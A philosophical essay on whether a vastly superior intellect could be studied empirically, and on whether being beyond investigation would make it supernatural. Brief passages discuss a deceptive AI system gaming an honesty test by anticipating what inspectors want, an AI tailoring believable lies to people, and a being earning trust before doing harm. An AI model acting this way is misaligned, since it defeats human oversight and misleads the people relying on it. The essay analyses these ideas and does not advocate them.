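# Whether an Intellect Far More Advanced Than Ours Could Be Studied Empirically

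## What it would mean for a mind to be beyond investigation

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly exceeds the best human thinkers in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built or met one yet, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether people could study one empirically, by observing it and experimenting on it, as biologists study octopuses. Some writers expect it to be too far beyond us to study this way. A few compare it to a god, which raises the question of whether a mind that people could not investigate would still be part of nature.

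The 2016 match between the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol is a small example of the difficulty. Human experts at first dismissed the program's 37th move in the second game as a mistake, but it proved to be the turning point. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) treats the episode as evidence that when a system computes on a vastly larger scale than its observers, the "why" of its actions becomes physically inaccessible to them, so they can check that it succeeded but cannot understand how. That seems to read too much into one game. The argument applies only if no series of steps small enough for a person to follow leads to the move, and the experts who had called it a mistake later recognised what it did for the position, which is part of the "why". The game does show that predicting a system is separate from recognising what it is doing or judging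 its success, since the move surprised the experts even though everyone could see that the program was playing and anybody who knew the rules could tell who had won.

### How far above us, and in what way

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave an early definition of such a mind as a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". The philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped the restriction to machines. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest humans in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not have experiences. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects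 and do many things worse than a single brain does. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a very similar definition. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes it but sets aside "domain-specific" superintelligences such as the chess computer Deep Blue, a category that also includes AlphaGo.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by a group based mostly at Google DeepMind, sets a more demanding standard. It requires a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that does so perhaps ten times faster. The choice of standard matters here because a research community with laboratories, libraries and computers would investigate a superior mind, rather than one clever person. A mind could outclass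 every individual alive, and so meet Good's and Bostrom's definitions, while that community remained better than it at some kinds of work. A mind that met the 2026 standard would outclass its investigators collectively, at least as equipped in 2010, though their tools would presumably keep improving.

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, each of which would be hard to investigate for a different reason. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence does all that a human intellect can do, but much faster, so the obstacle to studying it is time. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of software minds running on ever faster computers. He thought that outsiders could for a while record its affairs and replay them in slow motion, but would fall further and further behind.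 A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Each member might be as easy to understand as a colleague, but there would be far too many for anyone to listen to.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains the idea through the difference between humans and other animals. Replaying such a mind's thoughts slowly would not help us understand them, just as slowing a physics lecture to half speed would not help a dog. This form provides most of the reason to worry that a mind could be beyond investigation. The other two forms are only somewhat reassuring, because on Bostrom's account each form could eventually produce the others, so a mind that is at first only faster than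 ours could later become smarter in kind.

### Six questions

A thing is empirically inaccessible to an investigator when no observation or experiment open to them bears on it. Calling something inaccessible therefore requires specifying both the investigator and the question. For a superior mind, there are at least six questions: whether we can detect it, test claims about it, predict its actions, follow its reasoning, check its results, and trust the evidence it lets us see.

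Detection is easy for a machine that people built themselves, but Hutter's virtual society shows how it could fail. Software minds would have good reasons to compress their information, and maximally compressed information looks exactly like random noise. Outsiders could still measure coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties of the hardware, but Hutter doubted that they would connect these measurements with intelligence. They could therefore observe the society as a physical process without recognising it as a mind.

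Testing a superintelligent mind may be too dangerous. Developers of ordinary software release an almost finished version to users and collect reports of what goes wrong. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, argued that this would be a bad idea for superintelligent software, and that running such a system to see how it performs is not feasible either, since a single failure might be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. In that case, people would have detected the agent and would know which trial would be informative, but could not safely run it. However, a digital mind would be a program, which operators can halt, slow down, and copy exactly, memories included, as Genewein and colleagues point out. A researcher could put one question to the same mind a thousand times from the same starting state, which is impossible with a human subject.

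Predicting a player's moves is different from predicting who will win. A club player facing a modern chess program cannot predict its next move, but can predict with near certainty that the program will win.

We can also predict a system without following its reasoning. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant and approves or refuses the loan. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it and learn the decision in advance. A complete list of the features and weights would explain the decision accurately, but readers would learn almost nothing from it. A short explanation that names the one or two most important facts is readable but leaves out the other 98 or so, all of which contributed. By Yampolskiy's strict standard, a decision is unexplainable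 when no explanation of it is both fully accurate and comprehensible. Psychologists study face recognition even though, as Yampolskiy notes, people cannot explain how they recognise faces.

Checking a result can be easier than finding it. In an example from Yampolskiy, a chess program gives up its queen and, when asked why, shows that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. A much weaker player who had no chance of finding the idea can still confirm the claim by working through the replies on a board. However, some proofs are too long for a person to check this way.

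The remaining problem is whether to trust the explanation. A small child who asks where babies come from may hear that the stork brings them, which the child can understand even though it is false. Yampolskiy expects a similar gap between a superintelligence and adult humans, and adds that an advanced AI could tailor highly believable lies to the mental capacity of particular people. The forced checkmate is safe from this worry because the line of play wins whatever the motive for showing it, but a system's account of its own intentions lacks that protection.

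### Measuring what evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. Suppose that inspectors think an AI system is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, and that they have a test which honest systems pass 90 per cent of the time and deceptive ones 30 per cent. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of honesty, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 and the probability of honesty from 50 to 75 per cent. But if a deceptive system is clever enough to work out what the inspectors hope to see, it too may pass 90 per cent of the time. The ratio is then 1, and a pass leaves the probability of honesty at 50 per cent. The result also depends on the starting odds, and Good held that every practical inference should take account of both the initial probabilities and the likelihoods.

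A ratio of 1 on one test does not make honesty inaccessible, because another test might separate the two hypotheses. Honesty is inaccessible to the inspectors only if every observation they could make has a ratio of 1, which is a demanding condition. Yampolskiy's arguments, for instance, concern complete and fully accurate explanations, and someone could accept all of them and still have plenty of observations that favour one hypothesis about a machine over another.

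### Out of reach for whom

Some barriers are temporary. An observer whose recorder is too slow for Hutter's virtual society needs a faster recorder. A lack of concepts can also be temporary. Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman observe in *How not to attack Intelligent Design Creationism* that human brains did not evolve to cope with quantum mechanics or general relativity, and that scientists overcame this limitation with much effort and mathematical equipment.

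Other barriers might be permanent for humans. Yampolskiy argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, that some possible minds have far more, and that no human could fully understand those minds. This argument rules out only full understanding. People can't hold a complete copy of a larger mind in their heads, but they might still be able to study it, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without holding a complete copy of the atmosphere in theirs. A different argument would be needed to show that there are thoughts no human could grasp even in outline.

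Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that an intelligent machine, being a physical device, can neither transcend the laws of physics nor compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. A superintelligence would therefore face the same limit as its investigators. The consequences of this limit are easy to overstate. Alfonseca and colleagues had concluded that people could not in general ensure control over intelligent systems, because doing so would solve the stopping problem. Fox found that the theorem usually invoked for such conclusions does not apply in general, so proving that a machine is contained or moral is not necessarily impossible. These results also concern arbitrary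 machines, and a proof about one particular machine may be possible even where no method works for all of them.

### From superior to supernatural

Ontological naturalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is the view that everything that exists belongs to one natural, law-governed order, with nothing supernatural. Methodological naturalism is the practice of seeking only natural explanations in science. Some philosophers treat this practice as a rule of science, while others, including Boudry and colleagues, treat it as a provisional conclusion drawn from science's track record.

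A very superior mind can look like a challenge to both. Adapting Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, Shermer (2002), in *Shermer's Last Law*, proposed that any sufficiently advanced extraterrestrial intelligence is indistinguishable from God. Being indistinguishable from God is not yet being supernatural, but a short argument appears to cover the remaining distance:

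1. An intellect vastly superior to ours would be empirically inaccessible to us.
2. Whatever is empirically inaccessible to us lies beyond naturalistic understanding.
3. So an intellect vastly superior to ours would lie beyond naturalistic understanding.

The conclusion follows only if "inaccessible" means the same thing throughout, and it is tempting to let the meaning shift. Premise (1) is most plausible if "inaccessible" means that people cannot follow a superior mind's reasoning with today's tools and concepts. Premise (2) is somewhat plausible only if the word means that no investigator could ever get any evidence about the thing in question. If each premise is read in its most plausible sense, the two together do not imply (3).

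The two premises also need separate examination, since they hold or fail for unrelated reasons. The first, that a superior intellect would be inaccessible to us, depends on facts about minds and evidence, and experiments can settle some of it. The second, that inaccessible things fall outside naturalistic understanding, depends largely on what "natural" means. It is true by definition if the supernatural is whatever science cannot reach, a definition that Boudry and colleagues call defensible but sterile. A person could think that a superintelligence would baffle us on all six questions and still agree with Fox that it would be a physical device.

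No AI system of late 2026 meets the standard that Genewein and colleagues set, but the best ones already surpass people at many tasks. For example, they have generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and ported a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks. Many of their mathematical results come with proofs that a computer can check, but much of their other work does not. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) observes that institutions are already delegating judgement to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine.

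## Clarke's third law and its claim about magic

Shermer's remark about extraterrestrials and God is a variation on the third law of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." Clarke seems to have meant something much weaker than the claim that no test could ever tell a superior intellect's handiwork from magic. That stronger claim would support the premise that such an intellect cannot be studied empirically.

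### How the law came about

Clarke's book *Profiles of the Future* (1962) grew out of essays for *Playboy*. One chapter, "Hazards of Prophecy: The Failure of Imagination", contains the idea behind the third law but not the sentence. In the chapter, as it appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke divides modern machines into two classes. Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would all have understood a diesel engine or a helicopter once they got over their surprise at the workmanship, but they could not have understood a television set or a nuclear reactor, because they lacked concepts such as electron beams and atomic fission. Clarke insisted that complexity was not the obstacle, since an early atomic bomb worked by banging two lumps of metal together. But a late nineteenth-century scientist told that two pieces of uranium 235 could release as much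 energy as ten thousand tons of coal would have answered "That's magic, not science."

The 1962 edition had only one "Clarke's Law", which held that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible and very probably wrong when calling something impossible. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, the French translation promoted another sentence from the chapter to a second law: the only way to discover the limits of the possible is to venture a little way past them. Clarke accepted this in a footnote to his 1973 revision, where he also added the third law and joked that three had been enough for Newton.

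Many people date the third law to 1962, but the biologist Jerry Coyne (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law*, could not find it in a library copy of the 1962 edition of Clarke's book. His readers traced it to a letter from Clarke in the journal *Science* of 19 January 1968, and Time's *Science Fiction* (1968) printed all three laws that July. The lexicographer Jeff Prucher (2009), in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)*, thought the original source might be a lecture of May 1967. In a 1999 foreword, reproduced in Arsov's *Quotes* (2025), Clarke wrote that all three laws had first appeared in the book, but a chapter of the same edition calls the first law the third.

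Clarke's third law may have first appeared in print in his letter to *Science* about flying saucers, where it was part of a case for expecting aliens to arrive by ordinary engineering. Clarke argued that interstellar travel would be a fairly simple feat of engineering within two or three centuries of achieving controlled nuclear fusion, so the real mystery was why no genuine alien craft had turned up.

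The idea is older than Clarke. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), a nineteenth-century engineer passes for a wizard. Skinner (2016), in *Arthur C. Clarke and the prospect of superintelligence*, finds the law in Rider Haggard as early as 1866, presumably a slip for 1886, since Haggard was a child in 1866. The medieval friar Roger Bacon often gets credit for the remark that the unlearned take many secrets of art and nature for magic, but WIST's *Quotations by* lists it only as "attributed". But in a passage from his *Opus Maius*, translated as *Roger Bacon on Experimental Science*, Bacon held that experiment can establish what nature does, what human skill does, what is trickery, and what the incantations of magicians amount to. His example was the claim, repeated by philosophers and theologians of his day, that only goat's blood could break a diamond. Bacon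 had seen for himself that diamonds break easily without it.

### Indistinguishable to whom, and for how long

The law does not specify who is trying to distinguish technology from magic, what tests they have, or how long they get. There are at least three ways to fill in these details.

The mildest reading is that advanced technology looks like magic to people who do not know how it works. Clarke's favourite "proof", in the 1999 foreword, fits this reading. In 1962 he would have believed that a book-sized object could one day hold a whole library, but he would have protested that no imaginable technology could find any word in it instantly and show it in scores of typefaces. However, people do not always see magic in technology they don't understand. Skinner points out that small children now know that drones and text messages are products of science, whereas people in a culture that already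 explained things by magic might well explain these by magic too. Most adults cannot explain how their phones work either, and *When Technology Ceases to Amaze*, in The New Atlantis, complains that they rarely try to find out, not that they suspect sorcery. Clarke's nineteenth-century scientist does not believe in magic either, and when he calls the uranium story magic, he means that it can't be true.

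On a second reading of the law, some people at some time have no test that would distinguish advanced technology from magic. Every observation they could make is equally likely under either explanation, so its likelihood ratio is 1. This is plausible in some cases, although probably fewer, and for less time, than one might expect. A chemist in 1890 could not have explained the energy in uranium, but could have started investigating the metal long before anyone had a theory of it. Chemists already had photographic plates, and uranium salts darken a plate through black paper, as Henri Becquerel found in 1896.

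How well such tests work depends on what "magic" means. Grieve-Smith, in *Indistinguishable from magic*, compares Clarke's law with the anthropologist James Frazer's account of magic. Under Frazer's law of similarity, harming an effigy harms the person it resembles. Under his law of contact, what people do to a thing affects someone who was once in contact with it. If uranium worked by similarity, a good imitation made of painted lead should work too. An experimenter who knew no nuclear physics could discover that it does not. io9's *Technology isn't Magic* complains that Clarke's law is wrong for most definitions of magic, which seems fair for definitions as specific as Frazer's.

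The third reading is that nobody could ever find a test that separates advanced technology from magic. This would make a superior intellect's work permanently inaccessible, but it is not plausible. The people who build a device can usually tell that it is not magic, so the claim would have to be about outsiders only, and outsiders can learn. Clarke's chapter includes the story of the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that people could never know the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which reveals it from starlight, proved him wrong, and within half a century of his death most of astronomy depended on such methods. Clarke told the story as a warning against calling things impossible for ever, so he probably did not mean that telling technology from magic would always be impossible.

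Clarke's *When Earthman and Alien Meet* (1968), a *Playboy* article that the letter cites and that appeared in the same month, also counts against the third reading. In it, he argued that legends and wall paintings could never prove that aliens had visited the Earth, and that only hardware could, such as a fossilised transistor radio in an undisturbed coal bed. That would work only if people could recognise alien hardware as hardware. He also imagined the America of Lincoln's time receiving modern television broadcasts. Viewers would not understand much of what they saw, but they could work out the principles of aeroplane design by watching aeroplanes fly. He did think a gap as wide as that between Neanderthals and New York City might shock people into giving up. Even then, the evidence would still be there for anyone who kept looking.

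The third reading becomes true if "magic" means a power that imitates technology in every observable respect, because no test could then separate the two. But this would be true however advanced the technology is, since no test could separate an ordinary toaster from a box of spirits that imitate a toaster perfectly. A defender of the law can also rely on the word "sufficiently". SF Encyclopedia credits Barry Gehm with the corollary "Any technology distinguishable from magic is insufficiently advanced," which is a joke but is logically equivalent to the law. If somebody finds a test that separates a device from magic, the defender can reply that the device was not advanced enough. Used this way, the law can never be wrong, but it gives no reason to think that any real device will ever be advanced enough.

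### A regrown limb

Suppose an amputee's leg grows back overnight after a stranger touches the stump, and doctors rule out fraud and mistaken identity. One hypothesis is that the stranger used advanced technology. Another is that the regrowth was a miracle, meaning the act of a power that does not work through any physical process. Suppose also that an observer initially considers technology 100 times as probable as a miracle.

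If a regrown leg is equally probable under both hypotheses, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it favours neither and the odds stay at 100 to 1. The leg is still excellent evidence that something extraordinary happened.

Now suppose the hospital's instruments recorded a large draw of energy during the night. Rebuilding several kilograms of tissue by physical means takes energy, so let the probability of such a reading be 0.9 if the stranger used technology and 0.1 if the healing was a miracle. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, which raises the odds in favour of technology to 900 to 1 and lowers the probability of a miracle from about 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

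If the instruments had detected no energy draw, the ratio would have been 0.1 divided by 0.9, which would have reduced the odds against a miracle to about 11 to 1 and raised its probability to about 8 per cent. Three independent cases with no energy draw would leave the odds at about 7 to 1 in favour of a miracle. But real cases would probably not be independent, because the instruments would miss a visitor's hidden power supply every time. The second and third readings would therefore add much less evidence than the first.

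These probabilities are invented, but they show that the third reading requires technology and miracle to be indistinguishable by anything anyone could ever measure. That includes the leg itself, the energy draw, the waste heat, the chemistry of the new tissue, and the distance at which the stranger can heal.

### Shermer's aliens and Coyne's God

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, defended his version of the law at more length in *Is God nothing more than a sufficiently advanced extra-terrestrial intelligence?* (2002). He began from the observation that technology develops far faster than biological evolution. Because space is vast and mostly empty, he thought there was virtually no chance that the first aliens we meet would be only slightly ahead of us. They were more likely to be about a million years ahead, and we would be to them as a *Homo erectus* in the middle of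 Manhattan would be to us. Western religions describe God as all-knowing and all-powerful, and Shermer asked how we could tell such a being from one that merely has vastly more knowledge and power than we do.

He is right that this would be hard. Suppose an alien gets one in a million questions wrong. It would answer 1,000 random questions without a mistake about 99.9 per cent of the time, and an all-knowing God would do so every time, so a perfect score would hardly help to tell them apart. A single wrong answer would show that the alien was not omniscient, but the questioners would need nearly 700,000 correct answers in a row to double the odds in favour of omniscience, and they would have to know all the answers themselves.

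Shermer added that a God who was only relatively more knowing and powerful than us would by definition be an extraterrestrial, but that does not follow. The Greek gods were neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and this does not make them extraterrestrials by definition.

Ten years later Shermer (2012), in *God, ET, and the Supernatural*, went further, concluding that science could never discover a deity, only a natural being with godlike powers. He argues that a God who never interacted with the world would be unknowable, while one who healed tumours or redirected bullets would have to move particles, which scientists could in principle measure. The argument is weakest where it infers a natural cause from a measurable effect. Shermer supports this inference by claiming that nothing is supernatural and that there is only the natural and mysteries nobody has explained yet. He also appeals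 to methodological naturalism, which he treats as a rule of science. The neurologist Steven Novella has similarly claimed that naturalism cannot be falsified.

Two days later, Coyne (2012), in *Shermer and I disagree on the "supernatural"*, replied that scientists look for natural explanations because doing so has worked, not because they have promised to accept nothing else. Physicists can't see electrons either, but infer them from their effects. Coyne would provisionally accept a god if, for example, messages turned up in human DNA, a well-documented Jesus returned and healed amputees, or prayers were answered only for Catholics. He granted that aliens might be responsible and said he would change his mind if evidence of them appeared. In the case of the regrown limb, Shermer gives a miracle a starting probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, while Coyne gives it a low probability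 that evidence can raise.

Coyne also objected that the universe is only about 14 billion years old, so evolution has had limited time to produce godlike beings. This objection seems weak, since Shermer's argument requires aliens with a lead of only a million years or so over us. Coyne's own concession that we might be unable to tell a god from advanced aliens is a more serious problem for him. If every observation were equally probable either way, the evidence could never favour God over aliens, and accepting God would depend entirely on how likely we thought each explanation was beforehand.

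His example of the Catholic prayers is better, because Catholics described their God long before any such test, whereas aliens able to answer prayers could do countless other things. Suppose that one such civilisation in a thousand would choose to answer only Catholics, and that the Catholic God certainly would. The pattern would then be 1,000 times more likely under God than under aliens, which would turn starting odds of 100 to 1 against God into 10 to 1 in favour. Those starting odds may be far too generous to one particular god among the many conceivable ones, but the evidence would still count in God's favour, except against the narrower hypothesis that aliens had set out to impersonate this God.

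Shermer is therefore right that no display of power could establish unlimited power, and that witnesses to an apparent miracle should consider aliens as a possible explanation. His claim that science could never find evidence of a deity depends on his definition of "natural". Coyne's reply shows that such evidence could exist, but not that it could ever rule out a determined impostor.

### From the product to the mind

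Clarke's law is about technology, something an agent makes. Elizabeth Stanway, in the University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law*, notes that Clarke did not extend it to a more general principle, and that he never doubted that discoverable laws lay behind even the most miraculous-looking feats. The law implies an unknowable mind only if we assume that whoever makes a baffling thing must also be baffling. Twain's engineer is a counterexample. King Arthur's courtiers cannot explain the engineer's devices, but they could easily understand that he wants power and status.

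Clarke's own examples involve a gap in knowledge rather than in intelligence. Archimedes was presumably at least as clever as most of the people who built radar sets, but a radar set would have baffled him because he lacked two thousand years of other people's discoveries. Shermer's *Homo erectus* is a different case, because it had a smaller brain as well as no technology. Shermer's argument rests on the slowness of biological evolution, so it supports a huge lead in technology. It supports a huge lead in intellect only if the aliens also used their technology to improve their minds or build better ones. Shermer does expect computing power to grow until it looks like omniscience, but Clarke's law does not support that separate prediction.

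Behavior can also be baffling when the objects involved are simple. In the *Playboy* article, Clarke suggested that alien cultures might act in ways incomprehensible to us, and he invited doubters to imagine an intelligent Martian at a baseball game, a chess tournament or the stock exchange. The Martian would easily understand the bat and ball as physical objects, but it would struggle to work out what the people were doing with them and why, which is a problem about minds.

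An agent's products can be good evidence about its mind. We could not tell from the regrown leg whether technology or a miracle produced it, but we could infer that whoever was responsible could distinguish a healthy human leg from a defective one and had some way of producing a healthy one. The leg would also be evidence about motives. If a being that wanted the patient to walk would regrow the leg 20 per cent of the time, and an indifferent one 0.1 per cent of the time, the regrown leg would favour the first hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of 200. It would be much weaker evidence of good long-term intentions, because a being that wanted to win people's trust before harming them might also heal the patient.

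## Why being out of reach does not put a thing outside nature

Even if people can never investigate a thing, that does not seem to put it beyond naturalistic understanding. A regrown leg would be evidence about the mind responsible for it. But suppose that nothing people could observe or do gave any evidence of what a superior mind thought or why. Some people would conclude that this mind was not part of nature, because they assume that naturalistic understanding extends only to what people can investigate.

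### How "supernatural" came to mean "untestable"

The premise owes much of its appeal to an American dispute about schools. Many people who opposed teaching creationism, or its later form, intelligent design, in biology lessons argued that science can't deal with supernatural causes. Judge John E. Jones accepted this argument in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005), writing that natural explanations are essential to science "by definition and by convention". The National Academy of Sciences had taken a similar position in 1998.

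The argument depends on methodological naturalism. Martin (2002), in *Justifying Methodological Naturalism*, explains this as the practice of assuming for the purposes of inquiry that God and ghosts do not exist, without claiming that they don't. The evangelical philosopher Paul deVries coined the term in 1983. He hoped that other sources of truth would be easier to defend if science kept to its own limits.

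Boudry and colleagues call the practice "intrinsic" when people treat it as a rule of science, which no observation could overturn, and "provisory" when they base it on science's track record, which strong enough evidence could outweigh. They compare the provisory version with the 1775 decision of the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris to stop examining perpetual-motion machines. The academicians could not yet prove from thermodynamics that such machines were impossible, but they had seen many fail and did not want to waste more time.

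The provisory version better describes what scientists do. Fishman's *Can Science Test Supernatural Worldviews?* describes a controlled trial of prayer with 1,802 heart-bypass patients. Patients recovered about equally well whether or not strangers prayed for them, and those who knew about the prayers did somewhat worse, possibly because the news made them anxious. It would be hard to say what the researchers were testing if science could not provide evidence about the supernatural.

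Defenders of the intrinsic version need to explain why no evidence could ever make a difference, and several do so by defining the supernatural as whatever science cannot reach. The philosopher Robert Pennock wrote that if natural knowledge enabled us to understand supernatural powers, then "by definition, they would not be supernatural". Barbara Forrest similarly argued that confirming a supernatural claim would only show that the thing had been natural all along. In *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* (2000), she quotes the geologist Arthur Strahler, who defined the supernatural as what is impossible to observe, measure or record. Forrest is more cautious, allowing that people might know the supernatural by intuition or revelation, but she objects that nobody has a procedure for checking such knowledge.

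Martin Mahner and Mario Bunge claimed in 1996 that supernatural entities are "inscrutable and inaccessible as a matter of principle". Fishman points out that they argued in the same paper that many supernatural claims conflict with scientific findings. If so, scientists have evidence against those claims, so the claims are testable by Mahner and Bunge's own account of testability.

Even if all these writers are right, they have not established the premise. Mahner and Bunge claim that supernatural things are inaccessible to science, whereas the premise is that things inaccessible to science are supernatural. All whales live in water, but it doesn't follow that everything that lives in water is a whale. The premise would follow from Mahner and Bunge's claim only if we treated "supernatural" and "inaccessible to science" as two names for the same thing.

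### A victory in words

Boudry and colleagues object that this definition settles the matter by words alone. They imagine creationists finding unmistakable evidence of a designer outside the known universe. Pennock would then have to reply that the designer was a natural phenomenon, and that he had therefore been right to say that supernatural causes have no place in science. This would matter little to the creationists, who would have shown that their designer exists, whatever philosophers called it.

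Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman, in *Grist to the Mill of Anti-evolutionism*, add that a definition of this kind biases inquiry against any evidence for the supernatural. They also point out that if supernatural forces were at work in the world, a rule against considering them would be a very bad one, since scientists who followed it would ignore something real.

The definition is equally unhelpful for a superior mind. If "supernatural" means only "beyond scientific investigation", then calling an uninvestigable mind supernatural just repeats that it cannot be investigated. It gives no reason to believe the other things people associate with the word, such as that the mind could break the laws of physics or existed before the universe did.

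Some definitions also count complete inaccessibility against being supernatural. *Can Science Investigate the Supernatural?* (Winthrop, 2016) discusses the philosopher Paul Draper's proposal that a thing is supernatural if it is not part of nature but can affect nature. Another philosopher, Steve Clarke, calls a world with no connection to ours "merely nonnatural", since it does not stand above nature in any sense. Such a world would be completely inaccessible without being supernatural. A god who parted seas would be supernatural even though people could observe the effect.

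### Natural things that nobody can reach

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light that leaves a galaxy more than about 17 billion light years away today will never reach the Earth. Astronomers can see some of these galaxies as they were long ago, but they will never see what is happening in them now. Galaxies cross this horizon all the time. If being out of reach put a thing outside nature, whatever happened in a galaxy after it crossed would be outside nature, although nothing special would have happened to the galaxy itself. Any astronomers living there could easily study those events, and might conclude by the same reasoning that events in our galaxy are outside nature.

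Many facts about the past are also out of reach. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head on the morning of his death was either odd or even, and presumably nobody will ever find out which, but that is no reason to think his hair was supernatural.

Naturalists have long accepted that some natural things are out of reach. Forrest quotes the twentieth-century American philosopher Sidney Hook, who denied that naturalism limits what exists to what people can observe. His examples included the past and the far side of the moon, which was part of nature before a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959. However, Hook insisted that any evidence for a thing must rest on some observed effect. We believe in the distant galaxies because we have seen their older light, and in Caesar's hair because we know what people are like. These examples show that a thing can be natural even when particular facts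 about it are inaccessible, but not that we should believe in things for which we have no evidence.

The historian Richard Carrier, in a 2007 blog post, argues that a natural thing can be untestable and a supernatural thing testable. The mechanics underlying quantum phenomena might be physically impossible to observe, but nobody would therefore call quantum mechanics supernatural, just as nobody would call the contents of a closed box supernatural because we cannot open it. If Carrier suddenly gained a Jedi's power to move objects by willing it, people would call that power supernatural, yet scientists could measure it in a laboratory.

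### Who is investigating, and what exists

The premise fails in these cases because access and naturalness are different sorts of property. The argument goes as follows:

1. Whether a thing is accessible depends on who is investigating it, with what tools, and what they want to know.
2. Whether a thing is natural depends on what it is and how it came about, whoever is investigating it.
3. So a thing can become accessible or inaccessible while remaining exactly as natural as it was.
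4. So a thing's being inaccessible to us does not show that it lies outside nature.

Step (1) is part of what "inaccessible" means. Step (2) holds because naturalism is a claim about what exists. The philosopher Sterling Lamprecht, whom Forrest quotes, held that naturalism's single system of nature includes everything, however spiritual, purposeful or rational. A very rational mind is therefore no exception. If naturalism were instead defined as the more ambitious view that science can describe everything there is, a single undiscoverable fact about Caesar's hair would refute it.

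A crow can't find out what a mortgage is. If being out of an investigator's reach put a thing outside nature, mortgages would be outside nature for crows but not for bankers. We could perhaps learn to talk this way, but calling a superintelligence "supernatural for humans" would again mean only that humans could not investigate it.

The premise that things out of reach lie outside nature could be limited to things that no possible investigator could reach. Distant galaxies and the number of hairs on Caesar's head would then not be counterexamples, since inhabitants of those galaxies could study them and someone in Caesar's time could have counted his hairs. This narrower premise is harder to refute, but it does not apply to a superintelligence merely because it is superior to us. A superintelligence could presumably examine at least some of its own workings, and another superintelligence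 could study it.

In Stanislaw Lem's story *Non Serviam*, which Boudry and colleagues discuss, a mind is wholly inaccessible to some investigators and quite ordinary to others. Computer scientists create conscious beings in a mathematical world whose dimensions are unlike ours. The beings argue about whether they have a creator. Their programmer listens but, for ethical reasons, never intervenes, so no experiment of theirs could detect him. He is outside their world, and they might reasonably call him supernatural. Yet his colleagues presumably find him ordinary, and if Lamprecht's system of nature includes everything, it includes both the programmer and the computer that his creatures live in. Boudry and colleagues use the story to make a different point, that the programmer could easily have revealed himself if he had wanted to.

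### Very powerful, or wholly other

People who compare a superintelligence to a god may mean either of two very different things. In *The Role of Metaphysical Naturalism in Science*, Mahner (2012) borrows terms for them from the philosopher Herbert Spiegelberg. An overnatural being differs from natural ones in degree. It is much more powerful or knowledgeable than we are, perhaps without limit, but we can partly understand it by comparing it with things we know. A transnatural being differs from natural ones in every respect, so we can say only what it is not, for example that it is not in space and not subject to change.

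Mahner argues that at most the overnatural is testable. Evidence can bear on a hypothesis only if the two have some subject in common, which is why Australian crime figures are irrelevant to quantum theory. If prayers healed the sick, this might be evidence for a being that somehow hears requests and considers them, because we know roughly what hearing and considering are. It could not be evidence for a being about which we can say nothing positive, because we would not know what it meant for such a being to do anything. Mahner thinks people disagree about whether science can test the supernatural largely because the two sides have different kinds of being in mind.

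A superior intellect made of ordinary matter would be overnatural at most. If it ran in a data centre, it would have a location, use electricity, give off heat and take time to think. People could know all this even if its thoughts were completely incomprehensible to us, so it would not be wholly other. It would probably not even be overnatural in Mahner's sense. He counts as natural anything that a general theory of things, their properties, their changes and their laws can describe, and a computer fits that description whatever it is computing.

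Mahner complains that believers switch between the two conceptions to suit their argument. They understand God's goodness by analogy with human goodness until someone mentions an atrocity, and then they call it a completely different kind of goodness. Someone might easily do the same with superintelligence, saying that its reasons would be utterly beyond us and then that it would surely keep us as pets. If the first claim is true without qualification, nobody has grounds for the second.

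### What the mind consists of

Philosophers who define the supernatural by its inaccessibility have alternatives. Boudry and colleagues apply the term to phenomena based on something beyond the spatiotemporal world of impersonal matter and energy that modern science describes. Carrier, more specifically, defines naturalism as the view that everything mental is entirely caused by, and depends on, things that are not mental. On this view, something is supernatural if it has a mental property or power that doesn't reduce to the workings of mindless parts.

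He illustrates the difference with a love potion. A potion that worked by carrying the right chemicals to the right places in the brain would be natural, even if the chemistry was far beyond us. A potion that simply had the power to cause love, with no relevant structure, would be supernatural. It would have to "know" that it was inside a person and what love was, without any mechanism for knowing.

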